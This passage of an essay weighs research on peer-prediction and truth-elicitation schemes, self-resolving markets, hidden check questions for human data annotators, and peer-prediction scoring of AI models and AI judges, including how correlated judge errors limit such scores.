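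That is a serious warning, but the experiment tested honesty more than effort. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that participants only had to report a signal they had already received. The experimenters also told them the payoffs but not that honest reporting was an equilibrium, which a real employer would have good reason to explain. Flat pay might do much worse when reviewers have to read for twenty minutes before each report.

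Other results are mixed. The 2016 paper by Gao and colleagues cites three studies in which people reported truthfully under such payments. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and judged the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". Most of the schemes are too complicated to explain to participants, and Lehmann suggests testing simpler ones.

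Lehmann is also sceptical of self-resolving markets, since a price that depends only on later prices can behave like a bubble. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, but the replications took too long, so they paid traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the real results to determine their pay.

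The evidence on hidden questions comes from people who label data for AI models. Liu and colleagues tested hidden questions with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Annotators who answered all the hidden questions correctly were more accurate on the ordinary ones than the rest. Obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", produced a smaller gap. Hidden questions can therefore identify careful annotators, but comparing those who passed with those who failed doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which models a similar contract, notes that poor labels often come from exhaustion or lack of expertise, and a bonus can't give annotators expertise they lack.

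Researchers have also begun to use peer prediction to score AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), three Llama models of different sizes answered questions in 85 subject areas, and a model much smaller than the largest of them served as the expert. Larger models earned higher scores, and scores tended to be higher where the models were more accurate. The scores were therefore related to quality, even though nobody had trained these models to earn high scores.

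A developer could use such scores to compare AI judges when gold answers are scarce, but the scores don't show whether judges agree because they are right or because they share an error. In Kohli's study, nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes because they made many of the same mistakes. If a judge and its reference both miss a subtle fault, peer prediction rewards the judge as though it had assessed the draft correctly.
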